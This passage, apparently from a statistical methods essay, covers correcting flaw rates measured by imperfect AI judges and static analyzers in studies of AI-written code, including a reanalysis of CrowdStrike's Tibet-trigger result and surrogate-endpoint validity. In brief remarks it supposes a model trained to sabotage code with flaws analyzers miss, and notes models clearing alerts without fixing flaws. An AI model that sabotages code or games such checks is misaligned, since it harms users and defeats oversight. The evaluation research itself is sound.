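where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of programs with the scorer's label, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of flawed and sound programs in the validation sample. Because the formula divides by J², a weak scorer makes every source of error larger.

When flaws are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the estimate of the scorer's specificity. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid test. The test's estimated specificity of 97% came from just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

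The correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) used an AI judge to check whether the films and products that four models recommended were in a catalog. Only three validation labels covered films outside the film catalog, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates for films came out below zero. A negative rate means the error rates assumed for the judge can't be right for that sample.

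Small samples also make the confidence interval less reliable. Rogan and Gladen's original interval relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a version that adds one success and one failure to the validation counts for each type of program. In their simulations with 200 validation labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

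If both conditions share the same error rates, the corrected difference is (f₁ − f₀)/J. With 500 programs per condition, the example's flag difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of 2.8. Dividing both by J gives a corrected difference of 4.0 points with a standard error of 5.1. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is no more statistically significant, because the correction scales the estimate and its standard error by the same factor.

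### What CrowdStrike's 85 labels can show

CrowdStrike checked its AI judge against a human annotator on 85 answers and reports an accuracy of 91% and an F1 score of 0.89. The judge therefore made exactly eight errors, since no other number gives an accuracy that rounds to 91%. CrowdStrike doesn't specify whether the F1 score refers to the vulnerable answers. If it does, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + errors), where TP is the number of vulnerable answers the judge identified correctly. With eight errors, F1 rounds to 0.89 only if TP is between 31 and 34.

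The published figures don't show how the eight errors divide between false alarms and missed flaws. With 32 correct identifications, three possible divisions give these corrected rates for the prompt with no context (19% flagged) and the control system in Tibet (27.2% flagged):

| The eight errors | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | No context | Tibet | Difference (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
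| All false alarms | 100% | 15.1% | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.7 | 3.10 |
| Four of each | 88.9% | 8.2% | 13.4% | 23.6% | 10.2 | 1.76 |
| All missed flaws | 80.0% | 0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 10.2 | 1.43 |

The corrected difference stays between 9.6 and 10.3 points for every possible TP and every division of the judge's errors between the two types, because J hardly changes when errors move from one type to the other. The baseline ranges from 4% to 24% and the risk ratio from 1.4 to 3.5, because both depend heavily on false alarms, which add the same amount to both rates. If the judge made only one type of error, then depending on which type, CrowdStrike's "almost 50%" could be about right or could understate an effect that more than triples the flaw rate.

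F1 is a poor guide to such questions. In Ravikumar's study, a rule that accepted every title as being in the catalog had an F1 score of 0.78, higher than one of the actual matching methods, but it overstated the share of titles in the catalog by 36 points. CrowdStrike could remove most of the ambiguity by publishing the four counts behind its two summary figures.

This reconstruction ignores the large sampling error in the 85 labels. If the judge flagged four of 49 sound answers, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 3% to 19%. At the upper end, false alarms alone would account for the whole 19% baseline. The sample also had a far higher share of vulnerable answers (36% to 49%) than either condition, so it probably included answers from weaker models or other prompts, for which the judge's accuracy may have differed.

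The calculation also assumes equal error rates in both conditions. If the true flaw rate was instead 13.4% in both, the false-positive rate would have to be 8.2/(1 − 0.134), or about 9.5 points, higher for Tibet (17.6% instead of 8.2%) to produce the 8.2-point gap in flags. A rise of about 5.4 points in the false-positive rate would be enough to explain the 4.4-point gap in the closer comparison, which used a control system with no stated location. CrowdStrike's audit could not have detected either change. If the company drew its 85 answers evenly from the 121 configurations, fewer than one on average came from the configuration with the control system in Tibet.

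### Why baseline error rates can make matters worse

A researcher might audit the scorer on baseline programs and use the resulting error rates to correct both conditions. This saves labels and works if the error rates are the same in both conditions. If they differ, the corrected difference is wrong by δ/J₀, because dividing by J₀ removes the shrinkage but also magnifies the differential error δ.

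For example, a rise in the false-positive rate from 15% to 20% creates a false effect of four points, and correcting with the baseline error rates increases it to 7.3 points.

Whether the correction helps depends on the size of the true effect. Take a J of 0.55 and a differential error of one point:

| True difference (points) | Difference in flags | After correction with baseline error rates |
|---|---|---|
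| 20 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

The correction greatly reduces the error in the estimate of the large effect, where shrinkage is the main problem, but the raw flags give a more accurate estimate of the small effect than the correction does.

Li's agents mostly differed by small amounts. Correcting each new version with the error rates measured on the old one raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' J was typically only 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by it magnified both differential error and chance. Chance alone doesn't explain the result, because correction multiplied the average error by 5.2 in the real data but by only 1.7 in simulations where the judges' errors did not depend on the agent. Correction did much less harm with a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, raising the error from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the part of the sample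 it completed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where correction strengthens a false conclusion. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a judge read their reasoning with the final answer removed. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
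|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with error rates from Qwen | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, which would have warned a researcher who checked both. But comparing J doesn't always help. On mathematics questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the models, yet correction with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. Error rates can differ even when J is equal. If the sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise by five points, J stays the same but the flag rate rises by five points.

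Fiedler also shows that any estimator that uses one set of error rates for both models must divide the observed difference by J to recover the true difference, so it magnifies differential error in the same way.

### The cost of separate error rates

Measuring the error rates separately in each condition removes this bias but takes many labels. Crayton tried it on the study of nonexistent films and people, with 48 labels for each prompt. The effect of insisting on a direct answer was 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the reference model. The correction gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. It moved the estimate in the right direction but was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect.

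More expert labels would help the Rogan–Gladen correction, but comparing the labels directly may be a better use of them. With the scorer in the running example and an unlimited supply of scored programs, the correction would need about 4,700 randomly chosen expert labels per condition to detect a rise from 20% to 24% with 80% power. Comparing the experts' labels directly, without the scorer, would take 1,680 per condition.

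Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate of a single rate is better than an estimate from expert labels alone. If the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half of the programs are flawed, and about 89% when 20% are. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

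### Combining expert labels with scorer labels

Rogan–Gladen uses the expert labels only to learn the scorer's error rates. But if the experts reviewed a random sample, their labels also estimate the flaw rate directly. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes use of this. For two conditions on the same tasks, it works as follows:

1. The scorer labels both programs for every task, which gives a difference in flag rates.
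2. Experts review both programs for a random sample of the tasks.
3. On that sample, the researcher subtracts the scorer's difference from the experts' difference. The result estimates the scorer's error in the comparison.
4. The researcher adds this error to the difference in flag rates on the tasks that the experts did not review.

Suppose the scorer finds a difference of 2.2 points on the unreviewed tasks. On the reviewed tasks, it finds 3.5 points and the experts find 5. The corrected estimate is 2.2 + (5 − 3.5) = 3.7 points. The scorer's error rates don't have to be equal in the two conditions, because the method measures the error in the difference itself.

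Plain PPI can be less precise than the expert labels alone, because a poor scorer adds more noise than information. PPI++ solves this with a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' difference + λ × (scorer's difference on unreviewed tasks − scorer's difference on reviewed tasks).

A λ of 1 gives plain PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the scorer. The researcher chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. In the example, the scorer's difference was larger on the reviewed tasks than on the others, which suggests that the reviewed sample exaggerated the effect by chance. A λ of 0.4 therefore lowers the estimate from 5 to 4.5 points.

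For a single flaw rate of 20%, with 2,000 programs that only the running example's scorer has labelled and 200 random ones that experts have also reviewed, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1.0 | +6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 | about 0 |
| PPI | 3.1 | 0 |
| Expert labels only | 2.8 | 0 |
| PPI++ | 2.5 | about 0 |

Only the flag rate is badly wrong, even though it looks the most precise of the estimates. PPI++ makes the 200 expert labels about as informative as 260 would be without it.

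Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen if the scorer is imperfect but better than chance and the expert labels come from a random sample. They also prove that no standard estimator based on the same yes-or-no labels can beat PPI++. In their test on Chatbot Arena data with 40 to 50 human labels, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen.

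Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because PPI is biased if the validation sample has a different flaw rate from the programs under study. Suppose 40% of the validation programs are flawed, compared with 20% of the programs under study. The running example's scorer flags 37% of the validation programs, which is three points too low, and 26% of the programs under study. PPI adds the three points to the 26% and estimates a flaw rate of 29%, when the true rate is 20%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 20%, as long as the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups.

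PPI++ is usually the better choice for a researcher who generates all the code, because they can draw a random validation sample from every condition. Someone who has only a published accuracy figure, as readers of CrowdStrike's report do, has to use Rogan–Gladen and assume that the scorer's error rates also apply to the code being compared.

PPI++ can also be wrong. On Fiedler's biology questions, with the same labels as the separate Rogan–Gladen correction, it estimated that Gemma led by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 9.0 to 19.5. Gemma did lead, but only by 4.8 points. An unlucky choice of validation questions could explain the error, since both models answered the same ones.

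### How few labels a judge saves in a comparison

PPI++ usually saves fewer human labels when estimating a difference than when estimating a single rate. A scorer often gets much of its accuracy from distinguishing tasks that usually go wrong from those that usually go right. That information helps estimate a single flaw rate, but it cancels when the researcher subtracts two results for the same task.

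Li derives a formula for this. Call the gain the fraction by which the scorer increases the effective number of expert labels, so a gain of 0.3 makes 200 labels worth 260. If the scorer's error rates, and the variances, are equal in the two conditions, then

gain for a difference = gain for a single rate × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e),

where r is the correlation between the true outcomes in the two conditions across tasks, and r_e is the correlation between the scorer's errors. If r is 0.6 and the errors are unrelated, the comparison keeps only 40% of the gain.

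The coding agents in Li's study had an r of about 0.6. The gain averaged 0.13 for a single success rate and 0.08 for a difference. With 80 reviewed tasks, the 95% intervals were 14.9 points wide with test results alone, 19.8 with plain PPI and 14.2 with PPI++. Reviewing more of the tasks on which a judge gave the two versions different verdicts didn't help, and the intervals were 15.0 points wide. For web agents, which the judges assessed more accurately, PPI++ made the intervals 13% narrower.

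Suppose 10% of tasks produce flawed code only under the test condition and 6% only at baseline. Detecting this four-point difference with 80% power takes about 780 tasks with expert labels for both programs. A gain of 0.08 reduces this to about 720 if the scorer can also label very many other tasks.

A static analyzer might do better in a prompt experiment. Two prompts that differ by one phrase often produce similar programs, and an analyzer with fixed rules will tend to make the same mistakes on both. If its errors correlate more strongly between the two prompts than the true outcomes do, the formula gives a larger gain for the difference than for a single rate. The researcher can estimate both correlations from a small pilot before deciding how many programs to send to experts.

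### Estimating errors without a reference standard

In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that a researcher without expert labels can still estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to two groups with different rates of disease. Their method is a latent-class model, which treats each patient's true state as an unobserved category.

For code, the tests could be CodeQL and an AI judge, and the groups could be easy and hard tasks. Each program shows one of four patterns: both scorers flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: a flaw rate for each group, and a sensitivity and specificity for each scorer. The model can therefore solve for all of them, given three assumptions:

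- The two groups have different flaw rates.
- Each scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups.
- Among flawed programs, and among sound ones, the scorers make their errors independently.

It also needs to assume that the scorers do better than chance, because otherwise swapping the labels "flawed" and "sound" would fit the data equally well.

The test condition and the baseline are a bad choice for the two groups, because the second assumption would then rule out differential error, which is the main concern. The first assumption would require a substantial effect, so the model would work worst when the effect is small or absent. It is better to fit the model separately in each condition, using easy and hard tasks as the groups. But scorers may miss more of the flaws in hard tasks, which would violate the second assumption.

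Independence is also hard to justify, as the overlap between Bandit and Semgrep in *SECDRIFT* shows. Shared blind spots are especially misleading. Suppose 10% of programs contain an SQL injection that both scorers find, another 20% lack an ownership check that both miss, and there are no false alarms. The scorers always agree, so the model would rate both as perfect and estimate a flaw rate of 10% instead of 30%.

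With three independent scorers, a single group is enough, because their eight possible patterns of verdicts supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. The researcher can then estimate the error rates separately in each condition, without assuming they are equal across conditions. But it is harder to find three scorers with unrelated errors than two. An analyzer, an AI judge and a prepared exploit would be a more plausible set than three analyzers with similar rules, though their errors may still be related if all three do better on obvious flaws than on subtle ones. Even a small set of expert labels helps to check the result.

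### Finding the tipping point

A tipping-point analysis works for scorer errors as well as for refusals. Here it asks how different the error rates would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For CrowdStrike's result, suppose that the judge had a sensitivity of 88.9% under both prompts and a false-positive rate of 8.2% for the prompt with no context, so the corrected baseline is 13.4%. The conclusion then depends on the false-positive rate for the Tibet prompt:

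| False-positive rate for Tibet | Corrected flaw rate for Tibet | Difference from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.5% | +13.0 |
| 8.2% | 23.6% | +10.2 |
| 12% | 19.8% | +6.3 |
| 17.6% | 13.4% | 0 |
| 20% | 10.5% | −3.0 |

A change in sensitivity alone could not explain the result. Even if the judge had found every flaw in the Tibet answers, the extra detections would account for at most about five of the 8.2 points, however the eight errors are divided. A skeptic therefore has to argue that the judge raised more false alarms about the Tibet answers, perhaps because words such as "Tibet" in the code affected its scores.

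The analysis should exclude any combination of error rates that gives a flaw rate below 0% or above 100%, as Edwards and colleagues recommend. Here, the false-positive rate for the prompt with no context can't be much above 19%, because the judge flagged only 19% of those answers. Previous audits can narrow the range further. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machines, relied partly on a blind test to set its assumed false-positive rates for reviewers, which were 5% to 10% on clear recordings and 15% to 30% on a group with many difficult ones. It also showed how the results changed for rates up to 60%.

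Crayton used a simpler version that allows for mistakes in the reference labels. If the true rate under each prompt could be up to five points above or below the reference model's estimate, any difference between prompts could be wrong by up to ten points. The 7.0-point effect of insisting on a direct answer could then be anywhere from −3.0 to 17.0 points. Of the three differences Crayton tested, only the largest, at −16.7 points, kept its sign. Erasing that difference would take 50 wrong labels out of 600, compared with 21 for the 7.0-point effect.

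An expert could test the skeptic's explanation of the CrowdStrike result directly, but would have to review about 220 of the 250 answers to each prompt. That would yield the roughly 190 sound answers per condition needed to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 8.2% to 17.6% with 80% power. With that many expert labels, CrowdStrike would hardly need the judge for this comparison.

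## Whether a change in analyzer findings predicts a change in real harm

Expert labels can correct a scorer's mistakes, but they don't help if the scorer measures the wrong thing. For example, one Bandit rule flags hard-coded temporary folders, and its alert is correct whenever a program contains one. Whether an attacker can exploit the folder depends on who else can write to it. If a trigger makes a model use such folders more often, the flag rate rises even if every label is correct, but the code may be no more dangerous.

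Analyzer alerts can stand in for flaws that an attacker can exploit, much as blood pressure can stand in for strokes. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint and use it because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain than the outcome that matters. *SECDRIFT* calls its flag rate a proxy that does not establish exploitability. A claim about harm needs evidence that contexts which change the flag rate also change the number of exploitable flaws, in the same direction and by a predictable amount.

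### A surrogate that failed in the CAST trial

People with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The treatment therefore worked in everyone who received it, as judged by the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

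The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, so the risk was 2.4 times as high on the drugs. Deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Nonlethal heart problems were equally common in both groups, so their frequency did not indicate the higher risk of death.

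*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

### The same paradox in code

Suppose that a context makes a model write tidier code but also makes it forget some important checks. A researcher scans 1,000 programs under each condition and attacks all of them (the counts are invented):

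| | Baseline | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Only trivial alerts | 240 | 120 |
| Exploitable flaw, with an alert | 60 | 80 |
| Exploitable flaw, no alert | 40 | 60 |
| No alert and no exploitable flaw | 660 | 740 |
| **Flag rate** | **30%** | **20%** |
| **Exploitable** | **10%** | **14%** |

The flag rate falls by ten percentage points while the share of exploitable programs rises by four. This can happen even if every trivial alert is accurate, meaning that the program does contain the flagged pattern. Flagged programs are also more likely to be exploitable within each condition. At baseline, 20% of flagged programs are exploitable, compared with 5.7% of unflagged ones, and under the test condition the figures are 40% and 7.5%. A researcher who validated the analyzer within either condition would find this association, then wrongly conclude from the lower flag rate that the context made the code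 safer.

Real code can behave like this. With Shahid and colleagues' security prompt, phi3 ignored far fewer error codes but made more unsafe copies.

### Prentice's criteria and the proportion explained

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), by the statistician Ross Prentice, proposed a strict definition under which a measure is a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on the measure is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, researchers check whether the surrogate predicts the outcome and whether it captures the whole effect of treatment. For code, the second requirement means that once the researcher knows the analyzer's verdict on a program, the experimental condition gives no further information about whether the program is exploitable.

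The paradox example fails this test, since a flagged program is twice as likely to be exploitable under the test condition as at baseline. But useful scorers fail it too. The scorer from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85% in both conditions. If the true flaw rate rises from 20% to 24%, the share of flagged programs that are flawed rises from 54% to 60%, so the condition still matters after accounting for the flag. Yet the difference in flag rates is always 0.55 times the true difference, so it always has the right sign.

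*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also hard to confirm that no effect remains, because a small experiment can easily miss one. Even meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee that a surrogate is valid. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Program length could be a common cause if longer programs have both more alerts and more exploitable flaws. In that case, removing the alerts alone would not make the programs safer.

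In 1992, Freedman and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with a proportion. If a treatment changes the true outcome by β, and by β_S after adjusting for the surrogate, then

proportion explained = 1 − β_S/β.

For the scorer above, β is 4 points and β_S is about 2.95, so the proportion explained is only 26%, although the flags track the effect perfectly. The proportion can also exceed 100%. If an increase in flags predicts five more exploitable programs per hundred but only two appear, β_S is −3 and the proportion is 250%. Because β is in the denominator, the proportion is very unstable when the effect is small. With 500 programs per condition, the interval for a four-point effect includes zero, so the proportion could take almost any value.

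### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, took a different approach. A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the true outcome, which isn't enough to show how they are related. They therefore used many trials, in two stages:

1. In each trial, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate (α) and on the true outcome (β).
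2. Across trials, fit a line that predicts β from α.

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. If it is close to 1, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the outcome. The individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients, after adjusting for treatment and trial. In a study of code, each context corresponds to a trial and each program to a patient.

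The individual-level association is often large while the trial-level one falls short of the usual thresholds, according to *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026). *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that the time patients live without the disease returning is a good surrogate for overall survival when they receive additional treatment for colon cancer. Tumor shrinkage, by contrast, failed as a surrogate for survival in most advanced solid tumors.

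The number of trials limits what this method can show. In an analysis of vaccine trials, *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) found that antibody levels would look like a strong surrogate for protection without the trials from one manufacturer, Sanofi, but that two of the antibody measures looked poor when those trials were included. Combining several markers into one index gave higher trial-level correlations, which suggests that a weighted index of alert types might predict exploitable flaws better than a simple flag rate.

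### A rough trial-level comparison for code

Lunghi and colleagues published results that allow a rough version of this analysis. They tried six methods of improving the security of AI-written code on three models. For each method, they measured the share of programs that worked and had no analyzer alerts, and the share that worked and were secure according to an independent test or judge.

On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag the solutions, the 18 pairs of effects have an R² of about 0.64. That looks encouraging, but the fitted line is

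change in working, secure programs = −12.4 + 0.47 × change in working, alert-free programs.

A method therefore has to raise the alert-free share by about 26 points before the line predicts any security gain at all. Part of the correlation also comes from PromSec, which broke so many programs that both measures fell. Without it, R² drops to 0.37. The ranges for the four methods that showed alerts to the model are more informative:

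| Models | Change in working, alert-free programs (points) | Change in working, secure programs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen2.5 models | +21.9 to +29.7 | −4.6 to +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +12.3 to +48.4 | −6.8 to +13.7 |

For the Qwen models, the analyzer's measure improved by more than 20 points with little or no gain in security. On BaxBench, where researchers attack running web applications, one method raised the share of DeepSeek's applications with no alerts by 1.6 points but lowered the share that were both working and secure by 10.3 points. The drop occurred mainly because following the alerts stopped applications from accepting outside connections.

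These pairs are not independent, since they share tasks and baselines. The methods were also designed to remove alerts, which gives a model an incentive to clear an alert without fixing the flaw. A prompt that mentions Tibet creates no such incentive, so alerts may track harm better in experiments that vary the prompt's context.

### Trial-level surrogacy in AI evaluation

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the trial-level approach to AI products. A company that changes a prompt or swaps a model can score the new version offline with an AI judge, or run a slower experiment on real users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, examines when the change in the offline score predicts the effect on users well enough to skip the experiment.

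The paper proves that validity within each experiment and validity across experiments do not imply each other. For one direction, suppose that flags rise in every context and that, within each context, the condition affects exploitability only through the code the analyzer flags. Flagged code is more dangerous than the rest in half of the contexts and less dangerous in the other half. Each context meets Prentice's criteria, but a rise in flags does not predict whether the code got better or worse. In the other direction, effects on the surrogate determine effects on the outcome but Prentice's criteria fail, as with the scorer above.

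Chance can hide a real relationship. The R² that a researcher observes is, in large samples,

true R² × reliability of surrogate effects × reliability of outcome effects,

where reliability is the true variance of the effects divided by their true variance plus the variance from sampling error. In Schultzberg's example, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. CrowdStrike's experiment could be worse. In the earlier example of 120 triggers with samples of the same size, the reliability was about 0.38. If that applied to both measures, and their errors were unrelated, an R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.09. Researchers can reverse this by subtracting the known sampling variances from the observed variances before calculating R².

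Differential error is a separate problem because more data doesn't remove it. In Schultzberg's example, a judge has a J of 0.85, and a change raises the share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%. The measured gain should be 1.7 points. But if the judge is three points less sensitive to good answers from the new version, it misses another 1.95 points (3% of 65), and the measured result is a loss of 0.25 points.

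Schultzberg tested the method on 183 experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction for noise, R² was 0.023. The measurements were precise enough that noise can't explain this weak relationship. But the experiments tested headlines rather than code, and clarity is a different goal from getting clicks. The result shows that a precisely measured score can fail to predict an outcome, but it doesn't show that analyzer alerts fail to predict real harm.

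### How large a rise in alerts would have to be

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that supports a prediction of a real effect on the outcome. A researcher can use it to decide what to conclude from a particular rise in alerts, which R² does not allow. Schultzberg defines it by the risk of being wrong, so a researcher could set the threshold at the rise in alerts that leaves only a 10% chance that exploitable flaws did not increase.

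Suppose that the true effects of many contexts on flags and on exploitable flaws are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three points on each measure. Schultzberg's formula then gives these thresholds:

| Trial-level R² | Threshold if the flag difference is exact (points) | Threshold if its standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
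| 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

Getting a standard error of two points takes about 1,000 independent programs per condition when the flag rate is 26%. With that many programs, even if R² were 0.6, a four-point rise in flags would not be enough to conclude that exploitable flaws had increased. For the Upworthy headlines, the threshold was 134 points on a scale that ends at 100, so no judge score could have justified skipping the experiment.

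### Studies that score the same code both ways

Several recent studies combine static analysis with stronger tests, but none appears to measure changes in both analyzer findings and test results across many prompt contexts. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files and found no alerts in 654 of them. One AI agent then looked for flaws in those 654 files, and a second agent tried to exploit the flaws it suggested. The second agent confirmed a flaw in 83 of the files (12.7%).

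The 12.7% is a poor estimate for ordinary AI-written code because 88% of the confirmed flaws came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, a set of coding tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. Both agents also used the same model, so they could share mistakes. More importantly for surrogacy, Pourleyli and colleagues attacked only unflagged files. Without exploit results for the 701 flagged files, the study can't show whether alerts predict exploitability even for individual programs.

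*Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 flaws in AI-written programs were real, and found input values that trigger each one. The analyzers appeared to catch only two of these flaws, and both alerts were about an unrelated unsafe function in the same program. A study that labels whole programs would still count both as successes. Such coincidences could produce a correlation between alerts and harm that disappears when a context changes which functions the model uses.

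Exploit tests also measure real harm imperfectly. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) notes that each BaxBench scenario has only one to four security tests, which together cover 13 types of weakness. A trigger that adds a flaw outside those types would leave the measured harm unchanged. Successful exploits also differ in how much damage they do. Many of the flaws that Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed involved weak random numbers or excessive use of memory and processing time, which are easy to demonstrate but often less damaging than the theft of a database.

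### Designing the missing study

A surrogacy study for code would measure both effects in a large number of contexts:

1. Write about 200 contexts in groups named in advance, such as industries, places, customers and levels of detail.
2. Choose tasks that have functional tests and prepared exploits.
3. Generate about 360 programs per context and 5,000 for a shared baseline, then scan and attack all of them.
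4. For each context, calculate the change in the flag rate and the change in the share of exploitable programs.
5. Fit a line across contexts, correct R² for sampling error, and check how well the line predicts each group of contexts when the other groups supply the data.

The number of contexts comes from Schultzberg's simulations. With 200 interventions and a true R² of 0.5, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.11 when the sampling variance was half the true variance, and by 0.17 when the two were equal. Fewer contexts also make the threshold less reliable. In simulations that aimed for at most 5% wrong decisions, 20% of datasets with 100 interventions produced a rule that exceeded this rate, compared with 6% of those with 400.

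The number of programs the study needs depends on how much the true effect varies between contexts. If its standard deviation is three points, about 360 independent programs per context reduce the sampling variance to half the variance of the true effects. The total is about 77,000 programs, roughly two and a half times as many as CrowdStrike requested from each model. If the standard deviation is one point, the study needs nine times that total.

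Testing with prepared exploits takes less computation than having an agent attack each program, because an exploit written once for a task can be reused on every program for that task. Pourleyli and colleagues' agent used about 36,000 tokens per attempt to exploit a suspected flaw, so one attempt on each of 77,000 programs would take about 2.8 billion tokens. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) automates writing such exploits, and its tests matched or outperformed those written by BaxBench's experts for the same tasks.

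Scoring the same programs both ways can correlate the errors in the flag rate and the exploit rate. If one context produces more SQL injections by chance, both rates go up, and the shared error looks like evidence that flags predict exploits. In Schultzberg's simulations, where the true R² was 0.60, the estimate rose to 0.86 when the two errors had a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5. A researcher can avoid this by measuring flags on one random half of the tasks and exploits on the other half, or by using the task-by-task results to estimate the covariance of the errors and subtracting it along with the variances.

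Evaluations need to count broken programs separately. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, recommends reporting the share of programs that work, the share that both work and are secure, and the share of working programs that are secure.

Adding models improves the study, but testing ten models on the same 20 contexts doesn't give 200 independent contexts. The relationship may also differ between models, as it did between Qwen and DeepSeek in Lunghi and colleagues' results. The researcher should therefore fit a line for each model before combining them.

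### Why the result might not apply to political triggers

The easiest way to get large, measurable effects is to include contexts such as vague prompts and reminders to write secure code, but this can produce a misleading answer. Suppose reminders lower both alerts and exploitable flaws, while vague prompts raise both. The two measures will correlate strongly across all contexts, even if differences in alerts among the vague prompts, or among the reminders, don't predict differences in flaws. Schultzberg constructs such a case, in which two groups that each have an R² of zero have a combined R² of 0.81.

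Political triggers might also produce a different mix of flaws than vague prompts do. A vague prompt leaves out information the model needs, whereas a mention of Tibet may, if CrowdStrike is right, activate negative associations from training. If political triggers mostly cause missing checks, like the one that left the administrator's page open to anyone, exploitable code could become more common without any change in alerts. A model trained to sabotage code would be worse still, because its developer could choose flaws that analyzers miss.

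Including a few political triggers among many ordinary contexts doesn't solve this. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, one in five interventions came from a group in which the surrogate was only weakly related to the outcome. The estimated overall R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of the decisions to accept a change were wrong, when the intended limit was 10%.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they apply a surrogate to new patients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a surrogate may perform differently in groups with different characteristics. A surrogate's failure in one group also doesn't always predict failure in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from patients with recent heart attacks to people with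 other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

A researcher could test about 20 political triggers with exploits and check whether the results fall where the line predicts. Under the assumptions above, this would have 80% power to detect an average departure of about two points. But the researcher would then have exploit results for those triggers and would no longer need the analyzer to judge them. For a single suspected trigger, direct testing also requires far fewer programs. Detecting a rise in exploitable programs from 20% to 24% takes about 3,360 programs in total, compared with 77,000 for the surrogacy study. Validating the analyzer is worthwhile mainly for an organization that expects to screen many similar contexts.

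### Calibrating alerts against a small set of outcomes

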